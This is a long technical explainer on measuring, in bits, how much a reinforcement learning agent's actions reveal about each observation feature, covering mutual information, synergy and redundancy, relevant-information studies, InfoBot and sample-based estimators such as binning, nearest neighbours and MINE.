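# Measuring how much a reinforcement learning agent's actions reveal about each observation feature

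## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns from rewards to make a sequence of decisions. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each description, to increase the total reward. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The description is typically a list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and sensor readings, and each number is an *observation feature*. Many papers call the whole list the state, but Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses "observation" only for the partial information an agent receives when it cannot see its full state.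 "Observation" is the safer word because a policy can act only on the information it receives.

Nobody can tell from a large network's weights which features its actions depend on, but designers and operators have practical reasons to want to know. *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses the example of cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent receives the cart's position, the pole's angle and the rate of change of each. The paper then adds a hypothetical fifth feature, a random number unrelated to the cart or the pole. An agent that keeps this feature does needless computation at every step, and such inputs can also slow learning, so a designer would like a test that finds it. An operator may want to know whether the motor commands will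 change if a sensor fails, or whether they vary at all with the reading of a force sensor fitted for safety.

*Feature attribution* assigns each feature a number for its part in what the policy does. One family of methods gives that number in bits, the unit of information theory, by measuring how much uncertainty about the action disappears when an observer learns the feature. Even for a very small controller, the most direct version of this measurement can miss all of the features' influence on the action.

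### A controller with three features

Suppose a controller must balance a pole on a cart and receives three binary features. X1 is a sensor that reads 0 when the pole leans left and 1 when it leans right. X2 is a second sensor that always matches X1. X3 is a switch that makes the motor run normally at 0 and in reverse at 1. The action A is the command to the motor, 0 for left and 1 for right.

The cart has to move towards the side the pole leans to, so the controller sends the direction of the lean when the switch is at 0 and the opposite direction when it is at 1. In symbols, A = X1 XOR X3, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Assume the pole leans each way half the time, the switch is in each position half the time, and the two are independent. The four combinations of lean and switch are then equally likely.

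| Lean, X1 | Second sensor, X2 | Switch, X3 | Command, A | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (left) | 0 | 0 (normal) | 0 (left) | 1/4 |
| 0 (left) | 0 | 1 (reversed) | 1 (right) | 1/4 |
| 1 (right) | 1 | 0 (normal) | 1 (right) | 1/4 |
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 (reversed) | 0 (left) | 1/4 |

Anyone who knows the rule would say the command depends on the lean and the switch. A good measure should show this dependence from the table alone.

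### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The standard definitions, as Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, sets them out, start from a single event. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events carry more and a certain event carries none. *Entropy* is the average of this quantity over everything that can happen. For an action A it is

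$$H(A) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(a)}.$$

An agent that always takes the same action has an action entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, and k equally likely actions give log₂ k bits, the largest value that k actions allow. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word Shannon (1948) credited to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and the natural logarithm gives *nats*. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

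If an observer learns that feature X has the value x, some uncertainty about the action may remain. Averaging what remains over all values of X gives the conditional entropy H(A|X). *Mutual information* is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A|X).$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when A and X are independent. It is also symmetric, I(A;X) = I(X;A), so a feature provides as many bits about the action as the action provides about the feature. One can therefore read every figure below in either direction.

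*Conditional mutual information* does the same sum for an observer who already knows some other variables Z:

$$I(A;X|Z) = H(A|Z) - H(A|X,Z).$$

For the controller, H(A) is 1 bit, since the two commands are equally likely. If the observer learns that the pole leans left, the command is still equally likely to be left or right, depending on the switch, so H(A|X1) is also 1 bit and I(A;X1) = 0. If the observer learns only the switch position, the two commands are again equally likely, depending on the lean. The remaining rows of the table follow in the same way.

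| Feature or group measured | What the observer already knows | Uncertainty about A before (bits) | Uncertainty about A after (bits) | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X3 | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | X2 and X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | X1 and X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | X1 and X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | X3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | X3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
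| {X1, X2} | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {X1, X2} | X3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {X1, X2, X3} | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Measuring each feature alone and measuring what each adds to the other two both give correct values, but neither set of values shows which features matter. The first measurement gives three zeros, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the controller ignores all its inputs. The second gives I(A;X1|X2,X3) = 0, I(A;X2|X1,X3) = 0 and I(A;X3|X1,X2) = 1, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the controller balances a pole without regard to which way it leans.

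### Redundancy, synergy and groups

*Synergy* is information about the action that features supply only in combination, and *redundancy* is information about the action that several features each supply. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two sources provide about a third variable into synergy, redundancy and *unique* information, which only one of the sources provides. Here A is the action, X is a feature and Z is the other features. Measuring X alone gives I(A;X), which is the unique information from X plus the redundancy between X and Z, so it misses synergy. Measuring what X adds to Z gives I(A;X|Z), which is the unique information from X plus the synergy, so it misses redundancy.

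XOR is the textbook case of synergy. The switch tells an observer nothing alone and everything once the observer knows the lean, which is why X3 goes from 0 bits to 1. The two sensors show the redundancy, though only to an observer who knows the switch position: each then supplies the whole bit, and neither adds anything to the other. Westphal and colleagues call this pattern perfect conditional redundancy. Taking away either feature leaves the uncertainty about the target unchanged, but taking away both raises it. For the controller,

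$$H(A|X_2,X_3) = H(A|X_1,X_3) = H(A|X_1,X_2,X_3) = 0 \;<\; H(A|X_3) = 1.$$

The remedy is to measure the sensors as a *feature group*. The pair {X1, X2} carries 1 bit given the switch, and the switch carries 1 bit given the pair, as the rule implies. But the pair's value doesn't show which sensor the policy reads, because a controller with the rule A = X2 XOR X3 would produce the same table. Telling the two controllers apart requires a situation in which the sensors disagree, which the agent never meets unless somebody creates one, for instance by *masking* (hiding a feature or group by replacing it with something else).

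Adding up contributions one at a time does not get around the need for groups. The *chain rule* for mutual information splits the total into steps:

$$I(A;X_1,X_2,X_3) = I(A;X_1) + I(A;X_2|X_1) + I(A;X_3|X_1,X_2).$$

In this order, the controller's single bit splits as 0 + 0 + 1, with the whole bit credited to the switch. If the switch comes first, the whole bit is credited to whichever of X1 and X2 comes second. The total is the same each time, but the split depends entirely on the order the analyst chooses.

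Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, analyse the same structure as an XOR gate with one input copied. They argue that the copy should leave the synergy at 1 bit, since duplicating a part adds nothing to what the parts jointly provide. Two pairs now supply that bit instead of one, and in the controller those pairs are {X1, X3} and {X2, X3}. Adding a different feature can eliminate the synergy. If another sensor reported the correct command directly, that feature alone would provide the whole bit, and combining lean and switch would add nothing.

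Ordinary mutual information does not provide separate numbers for redundancy and synergy. For two features, subtracting the parts from the whole, I(A;X,Z) − I(A;X) − I(A;Z), gives the synergy minus the redundancy. Griffith and Koch build an example with one bit of each, where the subtraction returns 0 and the features appear not to interact. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that no subtraction of ordinary mutual information terms isolates the redundant, unique and synergistic parts, so separating them requires an added definition of at least one.

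Researchers have disagreed over that definition. Williams and Beer take, for each outcome, the smallest amount of information that any source gives about it, and average these minima. Griffith and Koch object with an example in which two features each determine a different bit of a four-valued target. They consider this plainly unique information, but the Williams and Beer measure classifies it as one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. In 2012, they saw no consensus on how to measure synergy. I think this disagreement matters less for a control policy than it might seem, because conditional mutual information for well-chosen groups doesn't require such a definition.

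Choosing the groups well is the hard part. Three features have 7 non-empty subsets, but twenty have 1,048,575, so an analyst usually has to decide in advance which features belong together. Correlation between features is an obvious guide and is enough to identify the two sensors, but it misses some redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) distinguishes source redundancy, which is already present in the inputs, from mechanistic redundancy, which arises from how the mechanism combines them. For example, suppose a motor runs only when two independent permits are both on. The permits are uncorrelated, but if either one is off, the motor is off. The paper's measure gives 0.311 bits of redundancy for such an AND gate, which no inspection of the inputs alone would reveal.

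### Averages over situations and attributions for one action

All the quantities above are averages over the situations the agent meets, but much of the work on explaining agents concerns a single action. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) review several such methods in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A saliency map takes the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to each feature. Integrated gradients add up such gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. Occlusion replaces a feature with a baseline value, often zero or random noise, and measures how much the score changes. Chen and colleagues object that these methods address only the action taken and don't explain why the agent preferred it to the alternatives.

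Occlusion gives different results from mutual information on the controller. Suppose the network computes its command from X1 and X3, and the baseline is 0. When all three features are 1, replacing either X1 or X3 flips the command, and replacing X2 has no effect. When all three are 0, the replacement changes no feature, so every attribution is 0 even though the network still uses the same rule.

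Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are another way to explain a single action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide among the features the difference between the policy's expected action when all features are known and when none are. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. For the controller, the probability of the command it actually sends is 1/2 for an observer who knows no features and 1 for an observer who knows them all. If unknown features take values that fit the known ones, the switch receives 1/3 and each sensor 1/12. Without the second sensor, the lean and the switch would receive 1/4 each. Adding a copy of a sensor therefore moves credit from the lean to the switch, even though the commands stay the same. Westphal and colleagues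 cite earlier findings that redundant information can invalidate Shapley-based results, and this example shows one way that can happen.

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) works through XOR one situation at a time. Each input alone gives 0 bits in every situation, and the two together give 1 bit in every situation, so the zeros for single features do not come from averaging. In other cases, averages hide differences. Williams and Beer give an example with three equally likely outcomes, which could be the commands "left", "right" and "stop". One source shows whether the outcome is "left", and the other shows whether it is "right". Each source gives about 0.918 bits on average, even though they identify different commands.

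A single reading can raise uncertainty about the action, although readings never raise it on average. Scarlett notes this in a footnote, and his numbers can be applied to a vehicle that brakes in 1% of time steps. Before any reading, the entropy of "brake or not" is about 0.08 bits. An obstacle light comes on in 2% of steps, and the vehicle brakes in half of those and never otherwise. Uncertainty rises to 1 bit when the light is on and falls to zero when it is off. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.02 bits, so the light provides about 0.06 bits of information about braking.

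The figures are averages over situations, so they depend on both the policy and the situations it encounters. Suppose the balancing controller follows the same rule, but the switch is at "reversed" only one time in ten. I(A;X1) rises from 0 to 0.531 bits, because the lean now predicts the command nine times out of ten, and I(A;X3|X1,X2) falls from 1 bit to 0.469. Someone who compared the two sets of figures without checking how often the switch was reversed might think that the controller had learned something new.

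### Shares of the action's uncertainty

Bits are awkward to compare between agents whose actions vary by different amounts. Mutual information cannot exceed H(A), so dividing by H(A) gives a share between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{I(A;X)}{H(A)}.$$

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient. Conditional mutual information can be divided in the same way. In the balancing controller, H(A) is 1 bit, so the share equals the number of bits. The switch accounts for none of the command's uncertainty alone, but for all of it given the sensors. In the braking vehicle, the obstacle light accounts for about 75% of the uncertainty about braking, even though it carries only 0.06 bits, which would look negligible beside a feature that carries half a bit in another agent.

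When the share for all features together is below 1, the rest is randomness in the policy that no feature explains. Suppose the balancing controller reverses its own command at random one time in ten. H(A) is still 1 bit, but the three features together now supply only 0.531 bits, and the other 47% is randomness. The ratio also needs a finite set of actions, since the entropy of a continuous quantity such as motor torque can be negative. Nor does it account for what the actions do. Scarlett points out that information in general depends only on probability, not importance, so a feature can account for almost none of the uncertainty in an agent's actions and still decide the one command that prevents a crash.

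## Information in the actions of small simulated agents, 2004 to 2019

In the 2000s, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire asked how little information about its situation an agent can use and still earn high reward. They worked in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, and their agents had so few states that a computer could calculate the probabilities exactly. The results are now of historical interest because they describe grids and finite tables rather than large neural networks, but later methods still use the same quantities.

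### The least information an optimal policy needs

Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, define *relevant information* as the least mutual information between the state S and the action A that an optimal policy can have:

$$I(S;A^*) = \min_{\text{optimal policies}} I(S;A).$$

These agents observe their whole situation, so "state" is the right word here. If one action is best in every state, the relevant information is 0 bits. If every state needs a different action, the relevant information is H(S), because the agent has to tell all the states apart.

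Between these extremes, the choice among equally good actions matters. For example, an agent in a 3 × 3 grid has its goal in the top right corner and is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. It moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Only east is optimal in the top row, and only north in the right-hand column. In the other four cells, north and east are both optimal, so several policies reach the goal equally fast.

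| Policy | H(A) (bits) | H(A\|S) (bits) | I(S;A) (bits) | Average steps to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North in two of the four cells, east in the other two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| East in all four cells | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 2.25 |
| A coin toss between north and east in all four cells | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| A coin toss between north and east in every cell of the grid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.69 |

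The relevant information, the minimum the task requires, is 0.5 bits. A policy can use 1 bit without reaching the goal any sooner, and ordinary training rewards only reaching the goal. Measuring 1 bit on a trained agent would therefore describe that agent's policy, not what the task requires.

An earlier definition, from 2001, made the agent choose at random among all optimal actions. Polani and colleagues show that this can count information the agent does not need. Their example has two equally likely states and two actions. Only action 1 is optimal in the first state, while both are optimal in the second. If the agent chooses at random in the second state, its action carries 0.311 bits about the state. An agent that always takes action 1 does just as well, and its action carries no information about the state.

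Insisting on strict optimality causes trouble too. A quiz contestant choosing between a door worth 100,000 and a door worth 99,999 would need a whole bit of relevant information to gain one unit. Polani and colleagues therefore let the agent give up some utility U, the reward it can expect, in return for using less information:

$$\min_{p(a|s)} \big( I(S;A) - \beta\,E[U(S,A)] \big).$$

A large β forces the policy towards optimal actions, and a small β favours using little information. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, pose nearly the same problem. They treat the policy as a lossy compression of the state, and their solution has the form

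$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{N(s)},$$

where p(a) is how often the policy takes action a overall, Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in state s, and N(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four undecided cells of the grid, north and east have the same Q. The exponentials cancel and p(a) is all that remains, which gives the coin toss. Still and Precup also point out a complication: a different policy visits different states, so the distribution behind the information changes as the policy changes.

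Polani and colleagues tried the method on a colony of cells that reproduces if it grows to 100 cells. At each step the colony invests some cells in growth, and these either double in number, with probability 0.4, or die. The number of remaining cells falls by a fixed proportion. When that proportion is one half, the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.28 on average and uses 4.84 bits about the colony's size. A slightly worse strategy succeeds with probability 0.27 and uses only 1.73 bits, 64% fewer. Strategies that use almost no information still succeed with probability 0.20. Most of the information in the optimal strategy's actions therefore adds very little to its chance of success, and the same could be true of a feature that supplies many of the bits in a trained agent's actions.

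### Sensing and acting as a channel

Relevant information concerns one decision at a time, but an action also changes what the agent observes next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004), in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, modelled this loop between action and observation as a communication channel. Their model has variables for the sensor reading, the action, the controller's memory and the rest of the environment at each time step. The environment determines the reading. The reading and the memory determine the action and the next memory, and the action and the environment determine the next environment. Information can travel along any of these links, including out through the actions and back through the sensors.

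One experiment placed an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at its centre. The agent's only sensor shows which of the four adjacent cells has the strongest signal, so each reading carries at most 2 bits. The agent starts in a random cell of a 5 × 5 square around the source, so identifying its starting cell takes 4.64 bits. An evolutionary search selected controllers whose memory, after five steps, had the most mutual information with the starting position. One population had to follow the signal, while the other could move freely. The agents that moved freely clearly stored more information about where they had started, because they could choose moves that made the next reading more informative.

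In a run on an 11 × 11 square, the evolved memories stored only a few simple properties of the starting position. One controller with eight memory states recorded whether the starting cell would be black or white if the square were a checkerboard, and whether it was in the northern or southern half.

Klyubin and colleagues drew the starting position independently of everything else, so they could interpret mutual information as a flow from the position to the memory. Recordings of an ordinary agent do not guarantee this independence. Suppose a cart controller alternates on a timer between ten steps of pushing left and ten of pushing right, and never uses its accelerometer. The accelerometer reflects the previous push, which matches the current push nine times in ten, so its reading carries 0.531 bits about an action that does not depend on it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and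 Nehaniv, 2008) later based a measure on this path from actions back to sensors. It measures the agent's potential to put information into the environment through its actuators and recapture it through its sensors, not which features its actions depend on.

### One stimulus feature, moment by moment

Researchers also evolved agents whose strategies nobody had designed, and then had to work out what those strategies were. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* analyses an agent whose neural controller evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The paper uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's variables change together over time.

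Williams and Beer (2010), in *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents*, tracked information about single stimulus features through an evolved agent over time. In outline, such an analysis runs the agent many times while randomly varying one stimulus feature, such as an object's size. At each moment, it computes the mutual information between that feature and each variable of interest, such as a neuron's activity or the agent's position. This produces a curve over time for each variable rather than one average for the whole run.

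The curves are most useful when an action depends on something the agent can no longer observe. In *relational categorization*, the right response depends on how two objects compare. Suppose a first object has one of four equally likely sizes, a second has one of the other three, and the agent should catch the second only if it is smaller. The first size alone carries 0.541 bits about the correct action, and the second supplies the remaining 0.459. The first object is gone when the second arrives, so information about its size must persist somewhere. One bit is enough to record whether the first object was among the two smaller sizes or the two larger. A neuron could hold that bit, or the agent's position could, if the agent moved left after a small object and right after a large one. The memory would then be part of the agent's observations, and someone who measured only at the moment of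 decision would attribute to position information that came from size.

For an agent that evolved to solve a relational task, an information analysis traced how task-relevant information came together in a decision. Explaining the geometry and timing of that decision still required a dynamical analysis of the same agent. Measuring information can show where information about a feature is and when it arrives, but not the mechanism that turns it into a movement.

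*The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* uses an information measure of how much an agent's internal states represent its environment, and tracks it across generations of evolution.

### Information about a goal

Some policies receive a goal G as well as a state S. I(A;G|S) measures how much the action A reveals about the goal to an observer who knows the state. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, use the term *relevant goal information* for the minimum I(A;G|S) needed to achieve a given level of performance.

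In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) use a T-shaped maze as an illustration, and the quantity is easy to compute there. The agent starts at the foot of the T, and the goal is at the left or right end of the bar with equal probability. Suppose the route takes five moves up the stem, one turn at the junction and four more moves along the bar. Once the position is known, only the turn depends on the goal, so I(A;G|S) is 1 bit at the junction and 0 elsewhere, or 0.1 bits averaged over the route. Without conditioning on position, I(A;G) is 0.5 bits, because every move along the bar also reveals the goal. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) penalise the unconditioned form for sensitive inputs, because their observer sees only the actions.

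Van Dijk and colleagues computed relevant goal information for a grid of six rooms in which any cell inside the rooms could be the goal. An agent could reach close to 90% of the best performance with half the goal information that the best policy used. Under the best policy, the information peaked in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and especially where routes between different doorways crossed. It was often lower in the doorways than in neighbouring cells. Only two moves are useful in a doorway, so the action can carry at most 1 bit about the goal, compared with 2 bits where four moves are useful. A low value can therefore occur because the agent has few useful moves, even if its choice between them depends strongly on the goal.

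They also measured how much of the goal information at each step was new, by conditioning on the agent's earlier actions as well as its current state. An agent approaching a doorway has to know whether the goal is in the next room, and once through, it has to know where in that room the goal is. Averaged over sequences of up to five steps, the amount of new information was largest at doorways and corners. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) treat such places as subgoals and use them to build a hierarchical policy automatically. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, also from 2011, they ask how a local decision can reduce the sensory information an agent has to process later, which a measure confined to the current step cannot capture.

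### InfoBot: a penalty on goal information

Goyal and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks. Where van Dijk and colleagues had computed the quantity for a table of states, InfoBot penalises it during training:

$$J = E[r] - \beta\, I(A;G|S),$$

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The information term equals the average divergence between the policy and a *default policy*, which is what remains of the policy after averaging over all possible goals. In the T-maze, the default policy turns left or right with equal probability at the junction, and the real policy always turns towards the goal. Goyal and colleagues give the name *decision states* to places where the two differ.

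Averaging over all goals is often impractical, so InfoBot uses a substitute. An encoder network turns the state and goal into a code C, and a decoder network chooses the action from the state and the code. The action cannot carry more information about the goal than the code does, which gives

$$I(A;G|S) \le I(C;G|S) \le E\big[D_{KL}[p(C|S,G)\,\|\,q(C)]\big].$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and q is a fixed normal distribution. Training penalises the right-hand side. This limits how much information the actions carry about the goal but does not measure it, because the decoder may not use all of the code.

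The first experiments trained agents in small mazes and tested them in larger ones. In a task of finding an object in one of several rooms, InfoBot succeeded 81% of the time in medium-sized rooms and 61% in large ones. A standard agent that received the same goal succeeded 56% and 36% of the time. The InfoBot network without the penalty succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the gain came from the penalty, not the architecture. After training on two-room mazes, InfoBot solved almost all mazes of ten small rooms by following the walls, which requires little information about where the goal is. The standard agent solved fewer than half.

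Goyal and colleagues then froze the encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states with a high divergence. In three-room mazes this agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 95% for two standard exploration methods. In five-room mazes it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for one of those methods and 0% for the other. Goyal and colleagues tried five penalty strengths in each grid environment and plotted the best, which favours InfoBot somewhat.

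The bonus results suggest that the divergence is high in useful places, but they don't establish that it is high only where the goal changes the action. Goyal and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a maze in which the "goal" input was a summary of simulated futures. They mapped the divergence and report that the agent used the summary only near decision points.

### Separate penalties for encoder and policy

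*Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a master's thesis from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses small worlds to test how strongly one can penalise information before reward falls. With a single penalty on I(S;A), agents in an open room and in a corridor with several zones kept a high reward at penalty weights up to 1.0 but performed worse at 5.0. However, the estimated information was also hard to reduce at moderate penalty weights, so the agents' steady reward there is poor evidence that they could have managed with less information.

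The thesis then adds an encoder that turns each observation into one of a finite set of codes. One penalty applies to I(S;C), the information the code keeps about the state, and the other to I(C;A), the information the action carries about the code. Combining nine weights for each penalty gave 81 settings per environment. In both environments, performance fell mainly when either weight was 1.0 or more.

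That threshold of 1.0 is a penalty weight, not a number of bits, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would halve the penalty's relative effect, so the threshold does not carry over to other tasks. The colony curve of Polani and colleagues is a more direct answer to the question because it gives the best achievable success for each number of bits, though only for a problem small enough to solve numerically.

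The two penalties also affected each other. Strongly compressing the policy could make the encoder use more information, while strongly compressing the encoder could lower I(C;A) by destroying the signal that the policy relied on. A low I(C;A) can therefore mean either that the policy makes little use of a good code or that the code contains little useful information. I(S;A) cannot exceed either of the other two quantities, so it would be low in both cases, and measuring it alone would not distinguish them.

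## Estimating information from an agent's recorded behaviour

Analysts have to estimate information for a neural network that reads continuous sensor values, because the exact calculations of the early studies are impossible there. They run the agent, record the observation and the action at N time steps, and apply an *estimator*, a procedure that computes an information quantity from a finite sample. All estimators make errors, some of which make an irrelevant feature look informative.

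Most estimators also assume that the recorded steps are independent. Consecutive steps of an episode usually resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less evidence than a thousand steps from separate episodes. For most recordings, the N in the formulas below is therefore larger than the effective number of independent steps.

### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator divides the range of each continuous variable into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and puts the frequencies into the definition of mutual information:

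$$\hat I(S;A) = \sum_{s,a} \hat p(s,a)\,\log_2\frac{\hat p(s,a)}{\hat p(s)\,\hat p(a)}.$$

Here S is the binned feature or feature group, with |S| possible values, and A is the action, with |A| possible values. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) distinguishes two errors in this method. Wide bins hide some of the relationship between S and A, which lowers the estimate. The observed frequencies also differ from the true probabilities, which raises the estimate on average.

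A small example shows why chance raises the estimate. If an agent chooses left or right by a coin toss, an analyst might record two steps along with an unrelated binary feature that is also set by a coin toss. One time in four, both the feature and the action change between the two steps. The feature then seems to predict the action perfectly, and the estimate from the counts is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so it averages 0.25 bits even though the true value is 0.

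For larger samples, the size of the error follows from the shape of the entropy function. Let an outcome have probability p and frequency p̂ in N independent steps. The frequency is right on average, with variance p(1−p)/N. Entropy adds up terms of the form −p ln p, and this function curves downwards, so random errors in p̂ lower its average. To a second-order approximation, the loss is half the variance times 1/p, the size of the second derivative:

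$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1-p}{2N}.$$

Adding this up over K outcomes gives (K−1)/(2N) nats, so counting underestimates entropy by about that much. Mutual information equals H(S) + H(A) − H(S,A), and the joint entropy has the most outcomes and therefore the largest loss. Subtracting it leaves an upward bias:

$$\frac{(|S||A|-1)-(|S|-1)-(|A|-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats} = \frac{(|S|-1)(|A|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

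For a feature with 10 bins, an agent with 5 actions and a recording of 200 steps, the bias is 9 × 4 / (2 × 200 × 0.693), or about 0.13 bits, even if the agent ignores the feature. With 1,000 steps it falls to 0.026 bits. But a group of three such features has 1,000 cells, and for 1,000 steps the formula gives 2.9 bits. This exceeds 2.3 bits, the maximum possible with five actions, so the approximation is not valid here. With about one step per cell, many cells contain only one action, and the features appear to predict it perfectly.

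Conditioning on other features increases the bias. I(A;X|Z) is I(A;X,Z) minus I(A;Z), so its bias is the difference between their biases, |Z|(|X|−1)(|A|−1)/(2N ln 2). If Z has 10 bins, the bias of 0.026 bits becomes 0.26 bits. The bias also depends on how many cells the agent visits, so the estimate can rise during training simply because the agent is exploring more of its environment.

Subtracting the formula's value from the estimate helps, but Kraskov and colleagues warn that this first correction is often not enough. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a worst-case formula for the number of samples needed to guarantee a given margin of error. For 10 bins, 5 actions and a margin of 0.1 bits at 95% confidence, it requires about 3 million independent steps.

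Choosing the bins is hard too. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested bins that each held the same number of points. With very few points per bin, the estimate approached the entropy of the discrete variable, and with all points in one bin it was zero. The right answer lay between these extremes, but Ross found no simple way to locate it. The best bin size was about 100 points for one data set and about 600 for another, even though both had 10,000 points and the same proportions of each discrete value.

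### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by measuring distances between recorded points. For a continuous feature X and a continuous action A, their first formula works as follows:

1. Treat each time step as a point with coordinates (x, a), and define the distance between two points as the larger of their distance in x and their distance in a.
2. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
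3. Count the points that are closer than this in x alone, n_x, and the points that are closer than this in a alone, n_a.
4. Average over all N points:

$$\hat I(X;A) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_a+1) \big\rangle.$$

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so each point contributes roughly ln(kN / (n_x n_a)) nats. Suppose k is 3 and N is 1,000. If a point has 50 neighbours in x and 60 in a, it contributes about ln 1 = 0, as expected when x and a are independent. If it has only 20 neighbours in x and 30 in a, knowing x considerably narrows the likely values of a, and the point contributes about ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

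The main idea is to use one distance for all three counts. Separate entropy estimates would each use a different scale, so their errors would not cancel. In tests on independent variables, the formula gave zero to within statistical errors of about 0.001 to 0.0001 nats, though Kraskov and colleagues could not prove that this always holds. For dependent variables, a larger k reduces random error but increases systematic error, and they recommend a k of 2 to 4.

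Sensors with limited precision produce tied values, which invalidate the method's counts, so Kraskov and colleagues add noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the data. They also suggest rescaling the variables to equal variance. On one very skewed distribution, the method failed until they took logarithms of both variables, even though this does not change the true mutual information.

*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) described the estimator's theoretical properties as unknown. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, then proved that it converges to the true value as the sample grows. Convergence can be very slow with many variables. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the approach to conditional mutual information and gives a bound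 on the bias that shrinks as N to the power −1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the sample size and d is the total number of dimensions of X and A. Halving the bound takes four times as much data with one feature and one action, and about a million times as much with 19 features and one action.

Many agents choose from a short list of actions, and the distance between "left" and "fire" has no meaning. Ross adapted the method to this case. For each time step, his version considers only the N_a steps with the same action and finds the distance, in the feature, to the k-th nearest of them. It then counts the m steps within that distance, whatever their action, and averages

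$$\psi(N) - \psi(N_a) + \psi(k) - \psi(m)$$

over all steps. This compares how densely the feature's values cluster for one action with how densely they cluster overall. Suppose a third of a long recording has the same action as the current step, and the third-nearest of those steps is the sixth-nearest of all steps. The contribution is then about 0.32 nats, because similar readings go with this action more often than chance would produce. In Ross's tests, a k of 3 worked well, and binning did better only with a lucky choice of bin size.

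### MINE and InfoNCE

Distances become unreliable when the observation is an image or a long list of features. Neural estimators train a second network to detect the dependence instead. In 2018, Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, which rests on the *Donsker-Varadhan bound*:

$$I(X;A) \ge E_{\text{real}}[T(x,a)] - \ln E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,a)}\big].$$

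The network T scores each pair of a feature value and an action. In a "real" pair, both come from the same time step. A "shuffled" pair combines a feature value from one step with an action from another, which breaks any dependence between them. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side.

If the action always copies a fair binary feature, the true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If T is 3 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest, every real pair scores 3. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the bound is 3 − ln(0.5e³ + 0.5), or 0.645 nats. A larger gap between the two scores brings the bound closer to 0.693.

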